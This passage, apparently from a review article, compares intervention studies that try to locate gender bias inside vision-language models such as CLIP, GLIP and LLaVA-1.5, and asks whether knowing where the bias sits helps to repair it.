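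Weng and colleagues then tried a more targeted change. They averaged the features of each picture with those of a face of the other gender, which reduced the score by 22.0% on COCO. GLIP's standard precision score fell only from 46.6 to 46.2. The method needs a second model to guess each person's gender, a practice that critics of gender tagging object to.

### Replacing activations after a change of wording

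In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that wrote *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied eight generative models. They asked each model whether a photograph showed, for example, a female nurse, then repeated the question with the other gender. While the model processed the second question, they partly replaced one layer's activations with those from the first, and measured how far the preference for "yes" moved back toward its level for the first question.

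In the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model, replacing activations in the first language layer accounted for 33% of the total effect on FACET pictures, while replacing those in the last language layer accounted for 65%. The pattern varied between models, and in one of them it also changed when the question did not mention an occupation.

A model can change its answer in this experiment without being biased. If the photograph shows a female nurse, an accurate model should answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. The experiment therefore measures where the network processes gendered words at least as much as where it stereotypes people.

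Zhao and colleagues attribute 34% to 35% of the effect to image layers, which is also puzzling. LLaVA's image encoder does not receive the question, so its activations should be identical in both cases and replacing them should change nothing. The reported effect suggests that something other than the gendered word influenced the measurement.

The apparent conflict between Zhao's emphasis on language layers and Weng's on the image encoder is unsurprising, because each study found large effects in the part of the network that processes the input it altered. Zhao's experiment altered the question, and Weng's largest effect came from altering the picture. Yasser and colleagues examined only CLIP's image encoder, so their result cannot settle which part matters more.

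All three studies use intervention rather than correlation, but their controls test different things. Yasser and colleagues ablated random heads, which tests whether the choice of component matters. Weng used random splits, which test whether the bias score could arise by chance.

### Whether the location helps with a repair

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the layers with the largest effects were the best ones to alter. They weakened six layers of LLaVA-1.5, one at a time. Weakening the layer with the second-largest effect barely changed the bias score, while weakening some layers with small effects changed it considerably. They report a correlation of 0.33, but the six pairs of values in their results give about −0.18 when compared by the size of the effect, so even the direction of the relationship is uncertain. Weakening the image layers may have damaged the model's vision rather than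 reduced its bias.

Research on editing facts in language models has found similar problems. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), where a model recalled a fact explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation in how well edits worked, after accounting for the choice of layer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 between recall location and editing success in one model, but only 0.33 in another.

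A developer who found an attention head like the one in CLIP's last layer would therefore still have to test any repair on new photographs and count how often women and men receive each wrong label. For CLIP, those counts would need to include nurses as well as doctors.
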